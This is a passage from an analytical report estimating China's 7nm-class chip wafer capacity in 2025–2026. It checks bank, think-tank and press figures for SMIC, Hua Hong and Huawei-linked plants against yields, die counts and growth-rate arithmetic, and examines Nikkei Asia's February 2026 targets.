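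A teardown identifies a chip's process and die size, which can be combined with sales figures to estimate roughly how many wafers a product has used. For example, ten million phones with a 140 mm² processor would need about 37,000 wafers, or about 3,100 a month over a year, at a yield of 60%, the middle of the 50–70% range that CSIS gives for SMIC's phone chips. A lower yield would raise both figures.

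The last method is to ask people in the industry, as CSIS and the banks did. These sources may know things missing from import records, such as the transfer of equipment to SN2, but they may also report a plan as an achievement or leave out which nodes and companies a number covers.

### What UBS may have meant

UBS wrote that the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced plants could be 50,000–60,000 wafers per month or more in 2026, "from" 30,000–50,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware took the 2025 figure as China's existing capacity, but "expansion" more naturally means the capacity that the plants add in a year.

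The earlier figures are probably additions to capacity rather than totals, because additions fit better with the bank's figure for 2027. UBS had heard that China was aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 wafers per month by the end of that year. If the earlier figures are totals, capacity would grow by at most 30,000 in 2026 and then have to grow by 90,000 to 110,000 in 2027. If they are additions, and China began 2025 with the 20,000 that CSIS reported, capacity would reach 100,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026 and need another 20,000 to 60,000 in 2027, which is a much steadier path.

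But that reading would put China's capacity at 50,000 to 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, above SemiAnalysis' estimate for SMIC, even though SMIC was then the only Chinese company making 7nm-class chips. It would also mean the plants were adding more capacity in 2026 than the 40,000 wafers a month Zhao expected SMIC to add across all its nodes.

A broad definition of "advanced" would explain much of this. UBS put the word in quotation marks, and Tom's Hardware understood the figures to cover everything from 28nm down. That would include plants such as Hua Hong's, which was expanding its 28nm and 22nm production. The figure of 150,000 to 160,000 is therefore a poor check on any target for 7nm and below.

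### Chip shipments and the TSMC dies

Nobody outside SMIC could count its wafers, so another way to estimate its output was to work backwards from the number of AI chips that Huawei shipped, but estimates of that number also varied. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, said in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C, up from a total of 507,000 in 2024.

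Kessler's estimate and Jefferies' 50,000 wafers a month could both be correct, although Combs presents them as contradictory. CSIS estimated that a wafer yields about 16 fully working 910B dies, and that 75% of 910Cs survive packaging. At those rates, 200,000 910Cs a year would take about 2,800 wafers a month, or 6% of Jefferies' figure. SMIC could have used the rest for phone processors and other customers' chips, or left some of it idle.

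Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 wafers a month covers only AI chips, so it is also compatible with SemiAnalysis' 45,000. It is less bleak than Zafar's headline suggests. With 78 dies to a wafer and the bank's yield of 30%, 7,000 wafers a month would give almost two million working dies a year, enough for nearly a million two-die 910Cs before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million single-die 910Bs.

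The yield of AI dies is uncertain by a factor of about two. CSIS's sources put it at 20% and rejected the Financial Times' figure of about 40%. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked with reduced performance. The lower figure fits better with CSIS's range for phone chips. Under the simple yield formula, an 18% yield for a 665 mm² AI die corresponds to 70% for phone chips, and a 40% yield corresponds to 82%.

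Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies is a bigger obstacle. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei held more than two million, while SemiAnalysis estimated more than 2.9 million. Huawei could use the dies in both the 910B and the 910C.

The stock was large enough for Huawei to have made every Ascend chip in SemiAnalysis' figures without any dies from SMIC. The 653,000 910Cs of 2025 needed 1.3 million dies, and the other 152,000 chips presumably needed one each. Most of the 507,000 chips of 2024 were 910Bs, so that year's chips used about 0.5 to 0.75 million dies. The total for the two years is 2.0 to 2.2 million, or 2.4 to 2.8 million if a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging. If the stock was only two million dies, SMIC would probably have had to supply some.

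In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of these dies. McGuire points out that the Ascend 950, planned for 2026, has less processing power than the 910C, which would be odd if SMIC could already make the 910C's large dies in quantity. Epoch AI similarly links the 950's smaller dies to Huawei's greater reliance on SMIC. Neither argument rules out SemiAnalysis' view that SMIC made many Ascend dies in 2025 but Huawei lacked the HBM to finish them all. Shipments would understate SMIC's production on SemiAnalysis' account and greatly overstate it on McGuire's.

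McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 for that year. Its estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026, when it expected Huawei to depend on Chinese-made HBM.

The delay between production and shipment also makes capacity harder to estimate. JP Morgan analysts estimate that a chip takes about six months from wafer start to completion and two more for packaging and assembly, according to 3DTested. A chip that Huawei shipped in December 2025 would therefore have begun as a wafer around April, when SMIC had just finished acquiring the extra equipment for SN2. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile from TSMC to run out by about June 2026. After that, Ascend shipments should become a better guide to Chinese production, with a delay of about eight months.

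### The August 2025 report of a tripling

On 27 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese chipmakers were aiming to triple the country's output of AI chips in 2026. One plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was to start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026, according to Reuters' *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia's dependency* (2025). The three plants' combined capacity could exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines. The Financial Times also reported that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%, 7nm Capacity Reportedly to Double* (2025).

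The evidence was thin. investingLive's *China seeks to triple output of AI chips* (2025) notes that the report cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the plans. It was also unclear who owned the plants. Huawei told the newspaper that it did not plan to have its own, but SemiAnalysis believed that Huawei owned and operated them.

If SMIC doubled its wafer capacity for AI chips and raised its yield from 30% to 45%, it would triple its output without the new plants. The target is ambiguous because the report gave no starting figure. If TSMC made half of the dies in China's 2025 AI chips, and that supply then ended, Chinese plants would have to make six times as many dies to triple the total.

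The plan for SMIC was also more ambitious than SemiAnalysis' forecast that its capacity would grow by a third in 2026, from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Doubling would take it to 90,000, more than SemiAnalysis expected even for 2027. Three new plants with a combined capacity of 45,000 would bring the country's total to about 135,000. This is not far from the target UBS heard about, and both may have come from the same people.

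The Financial Times also reported that the expansion would let smaller AI chip designers, such as Cambricon, MetaX and Biren, get more of SMIC's capacity. SemiAnalysis likewise expected that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of 2025. Huawei may have been a special case, because it has more influence over SMIC than any other customer, according to CSIS. In December, TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for N+2 capacity could sharply limit Cambricon's plan to more than triple its output in 2026. The shortage had not eased by the following summer. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability.

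## February 2026: what Nikkei Asia reported and how to read the numbers

By early 2026, banks and newspapers had reported several targets for China's advanced chip production, with different scopes and starting points. The figures Nikkei Asia published on 25 February covered the whole country and extended furthest into the future. They came from very few people, and the wording does not make clear what was being counted.

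### Who said what

The expansion itself has better sourcing than its size.

| Claim | Nikkei Asia's source |
|---|---|
| SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei-linked chipmakers are expanding or preparing production at the 7nm or even 5nm level | "sources briefed on the matter" |
| SMIC's co-chief executive Liang Mong-Song advised on repeating its Shanghai methods at its Beijing plants | three people |
| Hua Hong has joined the effort at the demand of central and local governments | three people |
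| Output is to rise from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 in one to two years | two people |
| China aims to add a further 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030 | one of those two |

Nikkei Asia did not say whether the two people work for chipmakers, suppliers or the government, or whether they got their numbers from the same place. SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei did not respond to its requests for comment, and the article cites no government document. SMIC's disclosures are little help, because the company does not describe any of its facilities as "advanced", an executive-level source told Nikkei Asia.

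Only one person gave the 2030 figure, but some retellings made it look better supported. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) credits it to "some sources". The Reuters summary, published by ARY News as *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), attributes both targets to "sources".

### Official plans give no matching figure

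China published its national 2026–30 plan for electronics manufacturing on 15 September 2026, seven months after the article. The plan puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first among its tasks for strengthening the industry's foundations, according to People's Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The numerical targets in that account are for the whole electronics sector: revenue above 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030, and research spending of 3.5%. The plan calls for refining mature chip processes "while advancing leading-edge nodes", but sets no target for the number of wafers. It also supports AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, which would need a large supply of advanced wafers.

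Shanghai, where SMIC developed its 7nm-class processes, released its own industrial plan in August. *Shanghai unveils five-year plan for new industrialization and modern industrial system* (Shanghai government, 2026) lists high-performance computing chips and chip-design software among the city's aims, again without numerical targets.

The closest thing to a public target for 2030 comes from industry. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) reported in March that thirteen Chinese chip executives had drawn up a plan for the country to meet 80% of its own chip needs by then. The plan also calls for a fully domestic 7nm line and stable 14nm production, according to Gerstl's *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs*. The figure of 500,000 is compatible with this plan because plants can use imported machines. But if one all-Chinese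 7nm line is a goal for 2030, reaching a 7nm capacity of hundreds of thousands of wafers by the same date would presumably require a lot of foreign equipment.

None of this rules out an unpublished target. Chinese officials would have reason to keep one secret, because publishing it would help the US government decide which equipment to restrict next.

### Wafers a month or wafers a year

Neither the Reuters summary nor Nikkei Asia's republished text gives a time unit for the figures. Tom's Hardware and a Korean summary by Asia Business Daily both took them as monthly. One way to check this is to compare the figures with the number of chips Huawei needs in a year.

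The table uses the die sizes and yields from the earlier sections. The yield is 30% for AI dies in the row based on SemiAnalysis and 60% for phone processors. The row based on Kessler uses CSIS's figure of 16 good dies per wafer.

| Chips made in a year | Wafers needed in a year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, Kessler's ceiling for 2025 | 33,000 | 2,800 |
| Dies for 1 million 910Cs and 500,000 910Bs, SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's production in 2025 | 107,000 | 8,900 |
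| 10 million phone processors of 140 mm² | 37,000 | 3,100 |

Every row exceeds 20,000 wafers a year. The AI rows are inconclusive because Huawei may have made most or all of its 2025 Ascend chips from dies obtained from TSMC. Phone processors are a better test, since TSMC stopped making them for Huawei in 2020. If SMIC made nothing else, 20,000 wafers would give 9 million phone processors if every die worked, or 5.4 million at a 60% yield. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, though not all have a processor of this size and class.

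The monthly reading fits much better. If 30 to 40 million phones a year use such processors, they would take 9,300 to 12,400 wafers a month. Adding wafers for the AI dies that SemiAnalysis estimates would bring the total to between 18,000 and 21,000, close to the article's starting figure. However, the number of phones is an assumption and the yields are uncertain.

Morgan Stanley's estimates also suggest that the figures are not yearly. Zafar reported the bank's figure for SMIC's AI chips as 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, or 84,000 a year. According to Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*, the bank put China's production on advanced processes at around 8,000 a month as early as 2023, or 96,000 a year. If the target of 100,000 were yearly, China would have almost reached it three years before it was reported. The 2030 goal would also be oddly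 low, because an extra 500,000 wafers a year is about 42,000 a month, less than the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC alone to have by the end of 2025.

The figures are therefore almost certainly monthly, and the calculations below treat them that way.

### 500,000 in all, or 600,000

Nikkei Asia reported that China wants to add "an additional 500,000 wafers of capacity". TrendForce, Asia Business Daily and the Tom's Hardware article also treat the number as an addition. The Tom's Hardware headline, which has China "targeting half a million monthly by 2030", reads as though 500,000 were the total.

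It is less clear what the 500,000 would be added to. The sentence follows the target of 100,000, so the most natural reading is a total of 600,000. The source could also have meant 500,000 on top of the present 20,000, with 100,000 as a milestone along the way, for a total of 520,000. Or someone relaying a rounded "500,000 by 2030" could have mistaken the total for an increase. The exact wording is weak evidence for choosing between these readings because it comes from a single unnamed source.

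Nikkei Asia also used "output" for the nearer target and "capacity" for the later one. China could therefore meet a capacity goal in 2030 and still produce far fewer chips that year than that capacity allows.

### What "relatively advanced" covers

Nikkei Asia did not define "relatively advanced". It gave 10nm as the usual cut-off for "advanced" chips and described the expansion as including the "seven- or even five-nanometer performance level". A later Nikkei Asia article, republished by KrASIA as *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026*, describes the same chips as "roughly on par with seven-nanometer and even five-nanometer chips".

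The low starting figure is better evidence for the narrow definition. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC was processing 20,000 wafers a month at its 7nm plant alone in December 2024. If the count also included SMIC's 14nm chips, or 28nm chips from SMIC and others, it should have been well above 20,000 by 2026.

This reasoning applies only to the nearer target, because the sentence about 2030 doesn't specify a node. Many of the 500,000 wafers could be for 14nm, 22nm or 28nm chips, which are much easier to make with the equipment China can buy. SMIC expected to add about 40,000 300mm wafers of monthly capacity across all its nodes in 2026. Five years at that pace would add 200,000 at one company, so 500,000 from the whole country would be ambitious but not outlandish if it included older nodes, and much harder if it were all at 7nm and below.

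### Why the starting figure is so low

If the figures are monthly and cover only 7nm and below, China's output of "less than 20,000" is less than half of the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have by the end of 2025. The SemiAnalysis figure covers only SMIC, but that cannot explain the gap, because a national figure should be at least as high as SMIC's.

Part of the gap may come from comparing output with capacity. Wafers take about six months to process, so those SMIC finished in February 2026 entered production around August 2025. If its capacity rose evenly from 20,000 to 45,000 during 2025, it was about 35,000 in August. New lines also run below capacity at first. This narrows the gap, but SMIC would still have been using little more than half of its machines' capacity during a severe shortage.

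The source may also have repeated an old number. The 20,000 that CSIS reported dates from before SMIC acquired machines from other Chinese chipmakers, and people who don't work on the production lines could easily have kept quoting it.

Alternatively, the count may cover only wafers for AI chips, which Nikkei Asia gives as the purpose of the expansion. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers a month would then fit within the 20,000, and SMIC would be using the rest of its capacity to make phone processors and other chips.

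Some forecasters adjust wafer numbers for yield, which makes them much smaller. Goldman Sachs appears to have done this in August 2026. It expects China's supply of 7nm-and-below wafers to grow by 46% a year from 2025 to 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026) gives Goldman's 2035 figure as 410,000 a month. Ten years of growth at 46% multiplies supply by 44, which implies about 9,300 wafers a month in 2025. That is less than half of what CSIS reported for the end of 2024, and makes little sense as a count of wafers processed. But Goldman puts SMIC's yield at 23% in 2026, and 23% of 45,000 is about 10,000. Its "supply" is therefore probably the number of perfect wafers that would contain as many working dies as the wafers actually processed.

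If Nikkei Asia's starting figure is also a count of good wafers, the target is implausible. At a 23% yield, producing 100,000 good wafers a month would require processing about 435,000, not far below SMIC's capacity at all nodes combined.

A simpler explanation for the gap is that the 20,000 figure was outdated or covered only AI chips. Either way, actual 7nm-class capacity in February 2026 was probably well above 20,000, and the headline's "fivefold" overstates the increase China needed. Tom's Hardware similarly said that doubling SMIC's capacity within a couple of years might look realistic if the company already had around 50,000 and could get all the equipment it needed.

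### How fast output would have to grow

The table gives the yearly growth needed from each starting point, counting from the end of 2025. The figures in the first column are minimums, because Nikkei Asia's sources said "less than" 20,000.

| Target, in wafers per month | From 20,000 | From 45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 after one year | 400% | 122% |
| 100,000 after two years | 124% | 49% |
| 500,000 by the end of 2030 | 90% | 62% |
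| 600,000 by the end of 2030 | 97% | 68% |

The growth rate needed to reach the 2030 goal depends more on the starting point than on whether the goal is 500,000 or 600,000. At 97% annual growth, capacity would nearly double every year for five years. Even from the higher starting point, it would have to grow by two-thirds every year.

Percentage growth rates can make the later years of the expansion look easier than they are, because each percentage point then requires far more machines. If China reaches 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2027, it must add 125,000 a year for four years to gain the other 500,000. If it gets there at the start of 2028, it must add 167,000 a year for three years. In Goldman's model, SMIC adds 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity a year from 2026 to 2031 and 20,000 a year after that, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply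 to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report.

Goldman's pace is enough to reach the nearer target of 100,000. Over two years, that pace would take SMIC from 45,000 to between 105,000 and 145,000 by the end of 2027. If SMIC started from 20,000 instead, it would reach 80,000 to 120,000, and Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants could make up a modest shortfall. These figures are for capacity, so output might not reach 100,000 until some months later.

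SMIC alone would not reach the 2030 target of 600,000. It would have 195,000 to 295,000 by then, so other Chinese companies would have to supply at least 305,000. In early 2026 none of them was making 7nm-class chips in volume. heise online expected Hua Hong to be processing only several thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of the year.

Goldman's 2035 total of 410,000 wafers a month also suggests a much slower schedule. If that figure counts only good wafers, and the yield by then is the 75% that Goldman projects for SMIC, Chinese plants would be processing about 547,000 wafers a month. China would then come close to the 2030 goal about five years late. If the figure counts all wafers processed, China would still be well short of the goal in 2035. Goldman forecast this total even though it expected China's chip investment to reach $82 billion in 2030, 79% more than it had estimated a year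 earlier.

### Compared with TSMC and the rest of the world

China's nearer target is equal to 8% of the roughly 1.3 million wafers TSMC processes each month, and 600,000 would be equal to 46%. The comparison is loose because TSMC's total includes many older lines, while the target is for 7nm and below.

A single new TSMC node is a better comparison. TSMC was just beginning 2nm production when Nikkei Asia published its article. By August, its monthly 2nm capacity was heading for 100,000 wafers, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). A target of 100,000 is therefore a normal size for one node at the world's largest foundry, though TSMC can buy any equipment it wants, including EUV machines.

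Those wafers also produce far more working chips. TSMC's yields can exceed 90%, depending on the chip's design and size, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. At a 23% yield, SMIC would need about four wafers to produce as many working dies of the same size as one TSMC wafer, so 100,000 SMIC wafers would produce as many as about 26,000 of TSMC's.

The world took six years from TSMC's first 7nm process in 2018 to build the 850,000 wafers of monthly capacity at 7nm and below that SEMI counted in 2024. TSMC, Samsung and Intel together added roughly 140,000 a year, and none of them faced equipment controls like those on China. To meet its 2030 target, China would have to go from 20,000 to 600,000 in five years, adding 116,000 a year without EUV. That is more than four-fifths of the world's earlier pace.

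### The doubts and the case for growth

Nikkei Asia wrote that it was unclear whether output could rise so much, because China has limited access to advanced equipment. An executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC said it was "hard to reach the sky in one step" and that restrictions still made a very quick expansion difficult. The executive's view is useful because a supplier has no commercial reason to play down a customer's growth and knows something about what the customer can install. Another person described the main bottleneck as "the quality and quantity of the output". More machines would produce more wafers but would not by themselves improve the yield.

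The article's sources also thought Chinese plants were unlikely to meet all of the country's demand for advanced logic chips, even with a drastic increase in output. Their view fits the nearer target of 100,000 wafers a month. Goldman expects demand to grow by 17% a year to 619,000 wafers a month in 2035, which implies that it was already about 129,000 in 2025. Their view fits the 2030 target less well. At that growth rate, demand would be about 280,000 in 2030. If China processed 600,000 wafers a month at the 50% yield Goldman projects for that year, it would have about 300,000 good ones, enough to meet all of that demand. The sources either expected China to miss the larger figure, expected much higher demand, or did not think all 600,000 wafers would be 7nm and below.

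Mark Li, a semiconductor analyst at Bernstein Research, was more optimistic. Li's checks with suppliers indicated that China's leading chipmakers were expanding and moving to more advanced nodes, and Li thought Chinese equipment makers had made "meaningful progress, except in lithography". That exception matters a lot for plants that depend on repeated exposures. Li spoke of "some room to grow" but did not endorse either target. Li also expected foreign equipment vendors to benefit from the expansion where export rules allow, which suggests that Chinese plants would keep buying foreign machines.

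## March to December 2026: progress at SMIC, Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants

China's target of 100,000 wafers depends on three groups of plants. When Nikkei Asia published its report in February, SMIC was already making 7nm-class chips and Hua Hong was preparing to. Several newer plants linked to Huawei had disclosed almost nothing about their owners or output. By December 2026, SMIC had added capacity at about the pace it announced and was using nearly all of it, but its accounts do not separate advanced wafers from the rest. Hua Hong had not publicly confirmed that its 7nm line was in production.

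### SMIC's plants in Shanghai and Beijing

SMIC developed its 7nm-class processes in Shanghai. CSIS estimated that its main 7nm plant there, SN2, had room for about 42,500 wafers a month, so SMIC cannot get near 100,000 a month without other sites. Nikkei Asia's sources said SMIC was repeating the Shanghai approach at its Beijing plants, with co-chief executive Liang Mong-Song as the top technical adviser. They gave no capacity or start date for the Beijing lines and did not name SMIC's Shenzhen plant as an advanced site.

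Copying a process to a new plant is quicker than developing one. Engineers install the same types of machine, transfer the settings for each step, and adjust them until trial wafers match those from the original plant. If a machine differs, perhaps because the original model is no longer on sale to China, they must retune that step. The new plant also starts with a lower yield, because its machines have their own sources of particles and misalignment.

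In January 2026 SMIC moved to take full control of its Beijing subsidiary for $5.8 billion, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Central. Jordamøn describes the subsidiary as SMIC's most advanced capacity, which is hard to reconcile with Nikkei Asia's account of SMIC's Beijing operations copying those in Shanghai. The purchase changes who owns the existing plant but adds no machines, so it is not a measure of expansion.

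### Capacity, prices and spending

Early in 2026 Zhao Haijun, SMIC's other co-chief executive, expected the company to add about 40,000 300mm wafers of monthly capacity that year, across all nodes. SMIC had a monthly capacity of 1.02 million 8-inch equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, according to *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*. A year later it had 1.117 million, an increase equivalent to about 43,000 300mm wafers, which was roughly the pace Zhao expected. SMIC added about 9,000 of those in the third quarter of 2026.

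Customers quickly filled the new lines. Utilisation was 93.7% in the second quarter, when revenue passed $3 billion for the first time. In August Zhao forecast third-quarter utilisation of about 95%, including the new capacity (东方财富网, *中芯国际赵海军：三季度计入新增产能后的产能利用率预计维持在95%左右高位*, 2026). Utilisation reached 97.3% that quarter, and revenue rose 33.9% from a year earlier to a record $3.19 billion. Zhao expects the shortage of foundry capacity to last into 2028.

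Reports conflict on whether SMIC would raise wafer prices in the third quarter. Global Times wrote in August that it would, and James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the company had told customers to expect "fairer pricing". But 东方财富网 quoted Zhao as forecasting steady prices for the same quarter. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC's average revenue per 8-inch-equivalent wafer rose by only 1.8% from the previous quarter, to about $1,008, and by 11% from a year earlier. Changes in product mix account for part of both increases. Any price rise in the third quarter was therefore either small or confined to some products.

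SMIC's capital spending fell from $1.84 billion in the second quarter to $1.09 billion in the third, less than the $1.27 billion it recorded that quarter for depreciation and amortisation. Payments for machines are irregular, so one quarter is weak evidence, but the figure shows no sign of a crash programme to expand capacity on SMIC's own books.

SMIC also put $1.31 billion into associates, companies it partly owns but does not control, up from $0.96 billion the quarter before. It did not name the recipients. Some of its associates are investment funds, so the money may not have gone to factories. If any of it did pay for new plants, SMIC's reported capacity would not include their wafers.

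### Why the accounts cannot show 7nm output

SMIC breaks down its wafer revenue by region, wafer size and application, but not by node. The applications are smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected and wearable devices, and industry and cars, with no separate category for AI or data centres. 凤凰网 estimates that over the year revenue from computers and tablets grew by about 60%, revenue from industry and cars more than doubled, and smartphone revenue fell by about 10%. Huawei's Ascend dies could be in either of the growing categories, but ordinary chips could also explain the growth.

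The utilisation rate is no more informative, because older lines make up most of the total. If SMIC had the 60,000 wafers of 7nm-class capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, out of about 496,000 at all nodes, its reported 97.3% could mean that the 7nm-class lines ran at 78% and all the others were full. It could also mean that the 7nm-class lines were full and the older ones had a little slack. The rate also counts processed wafers, so a wafer with ten working dies raises it as much as a wafer with seventy.

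Zhao attributed SMIC's growth to demand for "AI-related chips", according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The examples were BCD chips (which manage electric power), specialty memory and controllers, all of which go into AI servers alongside the main processors. This explanation does not involve 7nm. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a Beijing technology research institute, told Global Times that such supporting chips mostly use nodes of 28nm and above. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, similarly concludes from Chinese foundries' first-half results that they had proved they could run at full capacity and make money at mature nodes, but had not closed the gap at the leading edge.

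That reading is sound for the published figures, but Zhao's silence about the 7nm wafers SMIC makes for Huawei is poor evidence that output is small. SMIC is on the Entity List and gains nothing by telling the US government how many it makes.

Caitong Securities' revenue forecast for SMIC offers a rough check on China's nearer target of 80,000 extra wafers a month. *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) quotes the forecast, which has yearly revenue rising from $12.3 billion in 2026 to $16.2 billion in 2028. If SMIC met the target alone, it would sell 960,000 more wafers a year. At $4,000 each, they would account for the entire increase and leave no room for growth at older nodes. SMIC already earns almost $2,300 per 300mm wafer on average, and a 7nm wafer should sell for several times that because it takes far more work than a mature one. Caitong evidently does not expect SMIC to meet the target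 alone by 2028, though it may have left out a business that SMIC does not disclose.

### The claim that SMIC would double its 7nm capacity

Jordamøn wrote in May 2026 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity that year while running pilot production of a 5nm process, but gave no source. The claim probably comes from the Financial Times' August 2025 report. If so, it repeats an earlier plan and is not evidence of what SMIC did in 2026.

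SMIC's total capacity puts some limits on the claim. Doubling from the 45,000 wafers that SemiAnalysis forecast for the end of 2025 would require another 45,000, slightly more than SMIC added across all nodes in the year to September 2026. SMIC would have had to devote all its growth to 7nm or convert 14nm lines, which would then process fewer wafers.

If China started at 20,000, a doubling would have taken a little under half of the new capacity, which is much easier to believe. Because China's starting figure is uncertain, it is also impossible to say how demanding SMIC's plan was.

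### Hua Hong's 7nm line

Reuters reported in March 2026 that Hua Hong Group was preparing a 7nm process at Fab 6 in Shanghai, which would make it the second Chinese company with 7nm technology (carried in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, 2026). Fab 6 is the most advanced of the group's seven plants and belongs to Huali, its contract chipmaking business. It made 28nm and 22nm chips at the time.

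Four people told Reuters about the process, and three of them said that Huawei was collaborating on it. Two said the planned initial capacity was "a few thousand" wafers a month by the end of 2026, with more to follow. One said that Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, was using the line for tape-outs, in which a designer commits a finished design to a first physical batch for testing. Biren needed a new supplier because the US blacklisted it in 2023, which cut off its access to TSMC. Reuters could not establish how Hua Hong had developed the process, what its yield was, or who had supplied the main machines.

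Huali only began researching 7nm in 2025, with help from Chinese toolmakers including the Huawei-backed SiCarrier. Going from 22nm to 7nm in about a year would be remarkably fast. In 2020 Gu thought that even SMIC's direct jump from 14nm to 7nm would be extraordinary. Huawei's help is the most likely explanation, since Huawei had worked with SMIC on several generations of 7nm-class chips and could bring designs already adapted to multi-patterning. A single source also told Nikkei Asia that Huawei was giving Hua Hong technical support.

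Even so, the schedule was tight. A wafer usually takes six months to process, so a design taped out in March would produce its first chips in September, although a plant can process a trial batch faster. If tests then showed a fault that needed new masks, the corrected chips would arrive around March 2027. The target for the end of 2026 was for capacity, so Huali could meet it by installing the machines and still deliver hardly any chips that year.

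The US government also tried to slow the line. In May 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly sent several large chip equipment makers "is-informed" letters about Hua Hong's 7nm work, according to Tsai and Li. Such a letter tells a company that particular sales need a licence, and takes effect without a new public rule.

It is not publicly known whether the line started on time. In August, James still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. Hua Hong's public statements in late 2026 were mainly about a merger and its plants for older kinds of chips. Even if the line did start on time, its 3,000 to 5,000 wafers a month would be only about 4–6% of the 80,000 that China wants to add.

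### What Hua Hong's 7.56 billion yuan will pay for

Reuters linked the 7nm project to a deal announced in December 2025 by Hua Hong's listed company, then called Hua Hong Semiconductor and now Hua Hong Grace. The company planned to buy Huali Microelectronics and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.10 billion) for technology upgrades and research there. Chen's *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (2026) reports that the company completed the purchase in September 2026 and that its state-owned parent raised its stake. The company then raised the 7.56 billion yuan by issuing 59.0 million new shares at 128.06 yuan each, which it registered on 3 December, according to 华虹宏力's *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易实施情况暨新增股份上市公告书* (2026).

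That was too late for the money to pay for a line due by the end of the same month, although Hua Hong could have borrowed against it. The purchase also probably did not include the 7nm plant. Huali Microelectronics completed a split into separate companies in August 2025, shortly before the deal. The keywords of 证券时报's article on the regulator's approval, *芯片巨头，重磅收购获证监会批复！*, include 65nm and 40nm but no finer process. Those nodes suggest that the purchase covered Fab 5, the Huali plant that makes 40nm to 55nm chips, and not Fab 6.

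The valuation of Huali Microelectronics also suggests that it does not own both Fab 5 and the group's best plant. Valuers put the whole company at 8.48 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion, as of the end of August 2025. That would be low for a company with both plants, given that Hua Hong and its partners are putting $4.17 billion of capital into a single new plant for mature chips in Wuxi. The comparison is loose because an equity value subtracts debt.

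Fab 6 therefore probably remains with another part of Hua Hong Group. In that case, the 7.56 billion yuan is not for 7nm production, and the listed company's accounts will not show whether the 7nm line is running. The company's revenue rose to $987 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to DoNews' *华虹宏力*, but that total includes revenue from the business it had just bought.

Most of Hua Hong's disclosed expansion is for products other than 7nm-and-below chips. By June 2026, its second Wuxi plant, Fab 9, had all the machines for its planned 83,000 wafers a month. A third phase will add about 55,000 wafers a month, according to 陈's *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期 建12英寸特色工艺晶圆产线* (2026). On 4 December, Hua Hong said it was still moving machines into the third-phase plant and expected to start production in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *华虹宏力：无锡三期项目目前仍在设备搬入和产线调试阶段*.

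Both Wuxi plants use "specialty" processes, which are valued more for features such as built-in memory or tolerance of high voltages than for small transistors. Their wafers do not count towards a target for 7nm and below, although *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) calls Hua Hong's operations "advanced". The wafers could count towards the 500,000 for 2030 if that number includes older nodes.

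### The Huawei-linked plants

Huawei's role is harder to measure than SMIC's or Hua Hong's because most of the plants linked to it are run by young, unlisted companies that publish no results. The table separates what news organisations have reported about them from what remains unknown.

| Plant | Reported role | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| PengXinWei | A key base for Huawei's chip research and pilot production, according to Nikkei Asia | Owners, and whether it makes chips in volume |
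| Dongguan Guangmao | Founded in late 2023 with support from the city of Dongguan and Huawei; aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm, according to Nikkei Asia | Size of any Huawei stake, planned capacity, start date |
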